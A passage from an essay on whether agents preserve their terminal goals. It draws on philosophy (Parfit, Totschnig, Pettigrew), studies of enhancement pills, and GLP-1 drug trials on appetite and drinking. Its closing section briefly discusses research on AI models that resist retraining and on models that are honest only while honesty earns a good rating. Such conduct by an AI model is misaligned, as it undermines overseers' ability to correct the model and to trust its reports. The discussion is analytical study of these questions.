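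The philosopher Derek Parfit explained why in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Some desires are conditional on their own persistence. I may want to swim tonight when the moon rises, but only if I still want to swim then. If the desire has gone by moonrise, I lose nothing by staying on the beach, even by the standards I had in the afternoon. Ronya's desire for cake is probably like this, but a parent's desire that her daughter grow up safe is not. She wants her daughter to be safe next year whether or not she still cares then, and she would be horrified to learn that she was going to stop caring.

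Ronya and the parent can each want something for its own sake. Ronya doesn't eat cake to please her friend, and the parent doesn't want her daughter safe in order to get something else. So Southan was right that a goal can be terminal without giving an agent any reason to keep it, although a great many terminal goals do give such a reason, as his critics argued. That reason comes from what the agent wants and doesn't require an extra rule about protecting goals.

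### What this means for the editing test

The editing test fails on Southan's definition, because an agent can want something for its own sake and delete that want without making a mistake. We therefore couldn't tell whether the want was terminal by watching the agent delete it.

The test works better under the critics' definition. If having a terminal goal includes caring how the future goes by one's current values, then an agent that understands what an edit will do, and has nothing to gain from it, won't make the edit. If the agent makes the edit anyway, we could infer that the goal wasn't terminal in the critics' sense. But this inference works only when nothing else is at stake. Pinyaka said that he would need to see a reason to alter his values, and such a reason would usually mean that something else was at stake. The forest machine cared about the river's future by its current values,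 but it had a reason to delete that concern and did so.

Pinyaka's account of his own morality fits Parfit's distinction. If he avoids horrible acts only to avoid feeling horrible, deleting the aversion would remove both the feeling and his reason for avoiding the acts, and he would lose nothing he now wants. If he wants people not to be killed, whatever he feels about it later, he would be in Marian's position when he reached for the device, but with lives at stake instead of half a coat of paint. His willingness to edit himself would then be a mistake about how to get what he wants, not evidence that he had never cared.

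Southan also made a point relevant to the first premise. If programmers wrote an AI's code so that it could never revise its goal, he said, the fact that it kept the goal would have nothing to do with the thesis that rational agents preserve their goals. A defender of goal preservation can't count such a machine as a success, any more than Lumifer could count the survival of pinyaka's conscience.

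### A goal that changes with understanding

In *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020), Wolfhart Totschnig questions the assumption made so far that the agent knows exactly what its goal is and only has to decide whether to keep it. Philosophers generally use "autonomy" to mean the capacity to choose one's own goals, while AI researchers use it to mean a machine's ability to pursue a fixed goal without human guidance. Totschnig argues that the usual case against machines with the stronger, philosophical kind of autonomy rests on doubtful assumptions about goals and values, and that a general AI may well modify its final goal as it develops its understanding of the world.

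*Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* discusses his paper and sets out the case he opposes, which is essentially Omohundro's argument for goal preservation. That argument seems correct, but it covers only alterations that the machine foresees and evaluates in advance.

Learning can also change an end without settling what should replace it. For example, a woman might tend her family's shrine because she wants her ancestors' spirits to be at peace, and she might want this for its own sake. If she stops believing in spirits, she can't go on wanting exactly what she wanted, because she no longer thinks there are any spirits to be at peace. She could keep the shrine out of respect for the dead, turn her care towards her living relatives, or give up the goal entirely. Her old goal doesn't determine which of these would be most faithful to it.

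A machine could face the same difficulty. Its designers would have to write its goal in terms of some model of the world, and if the machine replaced that model with a better one, those terms might no longer refer to anything. The machine would then need a new goal, or at least a new interpretation of the old one.

A defender of goal preservation can reply that reinterpreting a goal isn't abandoning it. When the machine updates its picture of the world, it will look for the new goal that best fits the old one, so the old goal still governs the change. A machine that foresees the problem can also decide beforehand how to translate its goal. This reply works well when the new picture only refines the old one, as when a machine that wants to preserve a species learns that biologists have redrawn its boundary. It works less well for the shrine, where there may be no best fit. And some final goals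 change without any edit or decision, because the agent has understood more. Totschnig's argument is strongest for these changes, though it shows only that they are possible for a general agent, not how common they would be.

His argument also raises another problem for the editing test. Suppose someone offers the woman a device that would delete her wish for her ancestors' peace. At thirty she would refuse in horror, but at fifty she might use it to get rid of the last unease she feels when she passes the shrine. She still wanted their peace for its own sake at thirty, and what she learned in between doesn't make it a means to something else.

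### Giving every self a say

An agent might also question why today's values should decide alone. Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), argues that they shouldn't. When a choice may change what a person values, he thinks she should decide by a weighted average of the values of her past, present and future selves. If $u_i$ is the utility function of her self at time *i*, and $\alpha_i$ is the share that self gets, with the shares adding up to 1, then she should score an outcome *o* by

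$$U(o) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, u_i(o)$$

This is an attractive view of ordinary life. A man of twenty who despises comfort may want to give away everything he will ever earn, although he knows that at sixty he will probably want a warm house. It seems high-handed of him to ignore his older self completely. Past selves may have a claim too. On her second day, Marian no longer cares about the wall, but her earlier self spent a day on it and wanted it finished. Pettigrew's view lets her count that as some reason to pick up the brush, whereas the timing argument gives her old goal no weight.

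The view gives less comfortable results when applied to an edit. Suppose pinyaka is considering deleting his aversion to killing. For simplicity, this example leaves out his past selves. If he keeps the aversion, his present and future selves both score the result at 10. If he deletes it, his present self scores the result at −40 and his edited self scores it at 20. With equal shares, deleting scores −10 overall, so he keeps the aversion. If his present self has a share of a tenth, deleting scores 0.1 × (−40) + 0.9 × 20 = 14, so he deletes it. He chooses deletion whenever his present self's share is below a sixth.

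The obvious reply is that the edited self's preferences count only because of the choice they are helping to decide. If Gandhi refuses the pill, the contented murderer never exists and nobody has wronged him. Counting his satisfaction as a reason to create him also gives agents an incentive to become very easily pleased. In the example, an edited self that scored its life at 200 would decide the outcome even if the selves had equal weight. Pettigrew discusses how to put different selves' utilities on one scale, as his view requires, but an accurate common scale could still include a self who was ecstatic about something terrible.

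One could try to count what future selves want only when those selves will exist whatever the person decides. The man who will want a warm house at sixty would then count, and the murderer wouldn't, because he would exist only if the person chose to become him. But people deciding whether to have a child do seem to give some weight to how much they would love it, although the parent who would feel that love exists only if they go ahead. Perhaps people give weight to a possible future self only when it is someone they could respect now. That would explain why they consider the parent and not the murderer, and it would mean that present values still determine which future selves count.

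The weight a person gives her other selves in a decision reflects how much she owes them. Two mothers might love their sons equally, but one might give up that love because she gives a lot of weight to a future self who would be happier without it, while the other might keep it because she gives that self no weight.

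## What people and AI models choose when offered changes to themselves

Pinyaka predicted that he would alter his values if he had the tools and saw a reason. Nobody has tools that powerful, so nobody has fully tested his prediction. But psychologists have asked people which of their traits they would change with a pill, and doctors now prescribe drugs that weaken the desire to eat, which he mentioned.

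### Pills for kindness and for concentration

In four studies reported in *Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals*, Riis, Simmons and Goodwin (2008) asked young, healthy people whether they would hypothetically take drugs to enhance their own social, emotional and cognitive traits. Participants were much more reluctant to enhance traits they considered fundamental to who they are, such as social comfort, than less fundamental ones, such as the ability to concentrate.

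Mind Hacks' *Fearing pharmaceutical modifications* (2008) gives the full ranking of 19 traits by how fundamental people considered them. Reflexes came last, just below rote memory and wakefulness. Self-control and creativity were in the middle. The top four were mood, self-confidence, empathy and, highest of all, kindness. When people explained their reluctance, they most often raised concerns about authenticity.

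Moral disapproval doesn't seem to explain the pattern. People who thought an enhancement was morally acceptable were much more likely to want it legal, but their moral view didn't predict whether they would take it themselves.

Kindness is the trait on the list closest to Pinyaka's moral values, so this is some evidence that most people wouldn't be as ready as he is to edit such values. The evidence is indirect, because the studies were about enhancing traits, while Pinyaka was thinking of getting rid of something.

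Someone who wants others to do well for their own sake may still turn down a pill that would make her help them more, even though the same concern leads Gandhi to refuse a pill that would make him kill them. Suppose she counts a stranger's suffering as a tenth as bad as her own. A pill that made her count it as half as bad would lead her to give up things she now thinks worth keeping, which is a loss by her present values, even though they include real concern for strangers. She would have more reason to take a pill that cured her of being too tired and irritable to act on the concern she already has.

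People also became more interested in changing a fundamental trait when an advertising slogan described a drug as enabling their fundamental self rather than enhancing it, and they stopped preferring drugs for less fundamental traits. Perhaps people will accept a change if they think it serves the person they already are, or the wording may simply have swayed them. Either way, the result is awkward for the editing test, because the slogan affected which changes people wanted to make, while what someone wants for its own sake doesn't depend on a slogan.

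### Keeping what one already has

People might also refuse to change a value because they are used to it. The best-known evidence for this kind of attachment comes from a thought experiment by the philosopher Robert Nozick, who imagined a machine that could give you any experiences you liked while you believed they were real. People are generally reluctant to plug in, and many philosophers conclude that people care about contact with reality as well as pleasure. That would count against Pinyaka's view that reward is the only thing anyone values terminally.

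Felipe De Brigard suspected that people just don't want to leave the life they have. In *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010), he asked 72 American undergraduates to imagine learning that they had been living in such a machine all along, and to say whether they would unplug.

According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, 54 per cent of the students who heard nothing about their real lives wanted to return to them. Only 13 per cent did when De Brigard told them that they were really in a maximum-security prison, and 50 per cent did when he told them that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco. These percentages fit three groups of 24, with 13, 3 and 12 students choosing to leave. In groups that small, the gap between 54 and 50 per cent could be one student, but the prison result is too different to explain this way.

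De Brigard concluded that the students valued the life they were used to, whether or not it was real. If they had cared above all about reality, nearly everyone in the first group should have left the machine, and if they had cared only about pleasant experiences, most should have left for Monaco. In a later chapter, *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) adds that people may also be avoiding risk.

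Critics have objected that the students would have been leaving behind everyone they knew. A student who stays for the sake of her friends has a reason beyond preferring what is familiar, and later experiments suggest that the students' answers may therefore exaggerate the pull of the status quo. The answers are also hypothetical, and the imagined situation is very strange.

Even a modest pull of this kind is a problem for the editing test. A woman who has left the religion she grew up in might still dislike the thought of working on a Sunday. If someone offered to delete the dislike, she might decline because she has always had it and can't be bothered to change, and the dislike would then pass the test.

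One way to look for inertia is Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord's reversal test. Suppose Pinyaka had no aversion to killing and someone offered to give him one. If he would decline the aversion when he lacks it but keep it when he has it, he may just be sticking with whatever he has. But he may instead be judging the offer by his own values, since a man who didn't mind people dying would see little reason to acquire the aversion. To separate the two explanations, we would have to ask Pinyaka, with the values he has now, whether he would want someone to install the aversion if he turned out to lack it.

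### Turning down the desire to eat

Pinyaka didn't want his reward centre to stay wired to eating. People can now weaken that link with GLP-1 drugs, which imitate a hormone the gut releases after a meal. Companies first developed them for diabetes and then for obesity. The best known are semaglutide and tirzepatide, and tirzepatide also imitates a second gut hormone. The drugs slow stomach emptying and also seem to act on parts of the brain involved in appetite and reward.

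*Tirzepatide on ingestive behavior in adults with overweight or obesity* reports a six-week randomised trial with 37 people on tirzepatide and 39 on a placebo. After three weeks, those on tirzepatide ate about 532 fewer calories at lunch than at the start, compared with 8 fewer for those on the placebo. Before eating, the tirzepatide group also felt less desire for sweet, salty and fatty foods than the placebo group did.

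The change also appears in ordinary life. Camajani, Frigerio and colleagues (2026), in *Changes in Eating Behavior and Food Preferences After Semaglutide or Tirzepatide Initiation*, followed 38 adults with obesity for their first three months on one of the drugs. On a ten-point scale, their average craving for sweet food fell from 5.2 to 3.3 and their craving for savoury food from 6.9 to 4.6. These figures are less reliable than those from the trial because the study had no control group and nobody had validated the questionnaire.

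Most patients seem pleased to lose these desires. Pierret, Benton and colleagues (2024), in *A qualitative study of the mental health outcomes in people being treated*, interviewed nine people in London after 12 to 16 weeks of treatment for obesity or diabetes. The participants were extremely positive about losing their appetite, which they had hoped for. One man, who had lived with binge-eating disorder for about 25 years, said that when he started the drug, "it was like a switch had been turned off in my brain", and his thoughts about food vanished overnight. He planned to pay for the drug himself once the public funding ended.

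*Patient Experiences With GLP-1 Receptor Agonists* reports similar accounts from American patients in 15 states, who were interviewed in the summer of 2025. Stanford Medicine (2026) quotes one patient who described the old pull towards food as "almost frenzied", and felt unable to leave the kitchen without eating whatever was in sight. According to epocrates' *Stigma, cost, support shape how patients live with GLP-1s* (2026), patients consistently described the quiet as getting their control back. They resemble Frankfurt's unwilling addict in that they experienced their craving as a loss of control.

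These patients chose to start the drug and had to keep taking it for the desire to stay weak. *What Are the Experiences, Views and Perceptions of Patients, Carers and Clinicians* summarises interviews with people from tirzepatide trials for diabetes. Of those interviewed, 79 per cent counted a smaller appetite among the benefits and 96 per cent were willing to continue. So Pinyaka was right that people will remove a desire when they have the means and a reason, at least when the desire is for food.

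But some of them had probably wanted food for its own sake, like the machine that gave up its river for a bigger forest. One woman in the London study, who was taking the drug for diabetes, used to crave crisps and now doesn't touch them. She had presumably eaten them only for enjoyment.

These choices also fit badly with Pinyaka's view of reward. He expected that anyone who could rebuild their own hardware would pursue the reward directly. Camajani's patients reported a moderate loss of pleasure in food, averaging 3.7 out of 10. *Altered eating experience during GLP-1 receptor agonist therapy* likewise finds that some people in trials enjoy eating less, though researchers measure this inconsistently. If patients accept the drug knowing this, they are trading part of a dependable reward for health or control. Pinyaka could reply that being thinner and healthier is more rewarding than eating,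 and these studies can't rule that out. Also, nobody offered the patients a drug that would increase their pleasure.

### When the change goes too far

Some patients also lose interests they wanted to keep. *Resolution of anhedonia-like symptoms in patients treated for obesity with tirzepatide* describes three people who lost motivation and interest in things they used to enjoy. One, who called the feeling "the mehs", had worked hard to become more mobile and to have active time with their children, but no longer enjoyed either. The patient's doctor lowered the dose and added bupropion, an antidepressant.

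This is only one case, but it separates two kinds of desire more clearly than a questionnaire could. The patient had wanted to lose weight partly to have a more active life with the children. The drug also dulled that life, which defeated the purpose of taking it, so the patient had a good reason to reverse part of the change. The patient could still see that reason because the drug had left the underlying concern in place. If it had also removed the wish to enjoy time with the children, the patient might never have complained or gone to the doctor.

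A person's contentment after a change is weak evidence about what they lost. *Semaglutide and Tirzepatide in a Remote Weight Management Program* followed 339 people for a year. In the first month, 62 per cent of those on tirzepatide and 69 per cent of those on semaglutide reported a positive experience. By the twelfth month, this had fallen to 32 per cent on tirzepatide and 39 per cent on semaglutide, and about half of each group were neutral. Reports of a changed appetite fell from 21 per cent to 1 per cent among those on tirzepatide.

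Some of these people's appetites may have returned. But in *Semaglutide treatment in hypothalamic obesity*, patients whose obesity came from damage to a brain region that controls hunger said after two years that they were still free of constant hunger. Others may have stopped noticing the change, since people rarely think about not wanting something.

All of these changes are reversible, which makes them easier to accept than a permanent deletion. A woman in the London study said her cravings came back when she stopped the drug. About half of patients stop within a year, according to epocrates, and most regain weight. The drugs are expensive and often unpleasant to take, so stopping doesn't show that patients missed their appetites.

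### Drinkers who weren't trying to stop

Everyone in the food studies had a reason to want less appetite. By contrast, in *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder*, Hendershot, Bremmer and colleagues (2025) recruited 48 adults who met the criteria for alcohol use disorder but weren't seeking treatment. They excluded anyone who was actively trying to drink less. Half got weekly semaglutide injections for nine weeks and half got a placebo.

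Before treatment and again near its end, the researchers served participants their favourite drink in a laboratory. Participants could earn money by holding off for up to 50 minutes, and then had two hours to drink as much as they liked, up to a safety limit. Among the 25 people with complete results, those on semaglutide drank less. In the full group, semaglutide also reduced weekly craving more than the placebo did. People on the drug had fewer drinks on the days they drank, but there was no sign that they drank on fewer days.

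These participants agreed to take a drug, and their craving weakened, but they hadn't set out to lose a desire. We therefore can't learn from this result whether they would have chosen to remove the craving.

Klausen, Justesen and colleagues (2026), in *Once-weekly semaglutide versus placebo in patients with alcohol use disorder*, studied people who did want help. Their 108 participants in Copenhagen had both obesity and a drinking problem, and had drunk heavily on about 17 of the previous 30 days. All were offered cognitive behavioural therapy, and half also received semaglutide for 26 weeks. The share of heavy drinking days fell by 41 percentage points with semaglutide and by 26 with the placebo.

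Alcohol craving fell by 9.2 points on a 30-point scale with semaglutide and by 6.1 with the placebo. The placebo group, who had therapy and wanted to change, therefore saw about two thirds of the drop seen with the drug. Some of the placebo group's drop may have happened because people enrolled when their drinking was at its worst, but it still suggests that people can partly weaken their own desires without new technology.

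Fourteen people left the placebo group, five of them because of a "semaglutide prescription", according to the trial's records. Presumably these five had got the real drug from a doctor. If so, they actually chose to seek the change, though all of them had obesity and may have wanted the drug for their weight.

It isn't clear how the drug reduces drinking. *When weight-loss drugs reduce drinking* lists changes in the brain's reward system, weight loss and aversion as possible explanations, perhaps in combination. If the drug works through aversion, someone may want alcohol as much as ever but refuse it because it now makes her feel sick. In the Copenhagen trial, 31 of the 54 people on semaglutide had nausea, compared with 4 of the 54 on the placebo. Klausen and colleagues think nausea is unlikely to explain the result because it was mostly temporary, and the fall in craving suggests that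 people wanted alcohol less.

Even then, the desire may have weakened without going away. In a 2026 trial covered in Psychiatric News' *Oral semaglutide shows promise for reducing alcohol consumption*, Joseph Schacht and colleagues gave semaglutide tablets or a placebo to 50 people seeking treatment. According to epocrates, craving between visits fell more with semaglutide than with the placebo. But when the researchers exposed participants to alcohol cues in the laboratory, both groups craved it equally. An agent in a formal model either has a term in its utility function or doesn't, but a drinker can want alcohol less often and still want it badly when someone pours her a glass.

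Trials like these are the closest anyone has come to Pinyaka's experiment, but they involve desires that people already complain about. No comparable trial has tested a drug that makes people less kind. We have only people's answers to hypothetical questions, which suggest that they would be much more cautious about taking one.

### Asking an AI model

A developer can change an AI model far more thoroughly than a doctor can change a patient, so it makes sense to ask models what they think of being changed. Anthropic, for example, has interviewed its Claude models about their situation for the welfare assessments it publishes. But it is hard to know what such answers are evidence of.

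A language model first learns to imitate human writing, which includes many stories about robots that dread reprogramming. Its developer then trains it by rewarding some kinds of answer over others. Suppose a developer makes two copies of a model that treats its users well, then trains one on a thousand examples of calmly welcoming changes to its values and the other on a thousand examples of objecting to them. If asked whether they would accept retraining, the first copy will probably agree and the second will probably refuse, yet both might treat users exactly as before. Their answers would differ because of the examples, so the difference would be very weak evidence about why either copy helps its users.

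People's answers also depend on their upbringing. A child who hears that a good person would never give up her conscience will probably repeat it as an adult. But usually nobody has trained her to answer the exact question a psychologist asks, and researchers can compare what she says with what she does when a real drug is available. With a model, the developer may have shaped both the answer and the behaviour. Asking the model the same question in many ways would show whether its answer is stable, but not whether training produced it, since a well-trained answer would also be stable.

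It would be more informative to test the model the way one would test why Alice eats vegetables. If a model stops being honest with users whenever honesty no longer earns it a good rating, it was probably being honest for the rating.

Research on models that resist retraining distinguishes between protecting values for their own sake and protecting them for their consequences. A mother who keeps her love because it gets her up at night to care for her child is protecting it for its consequences.
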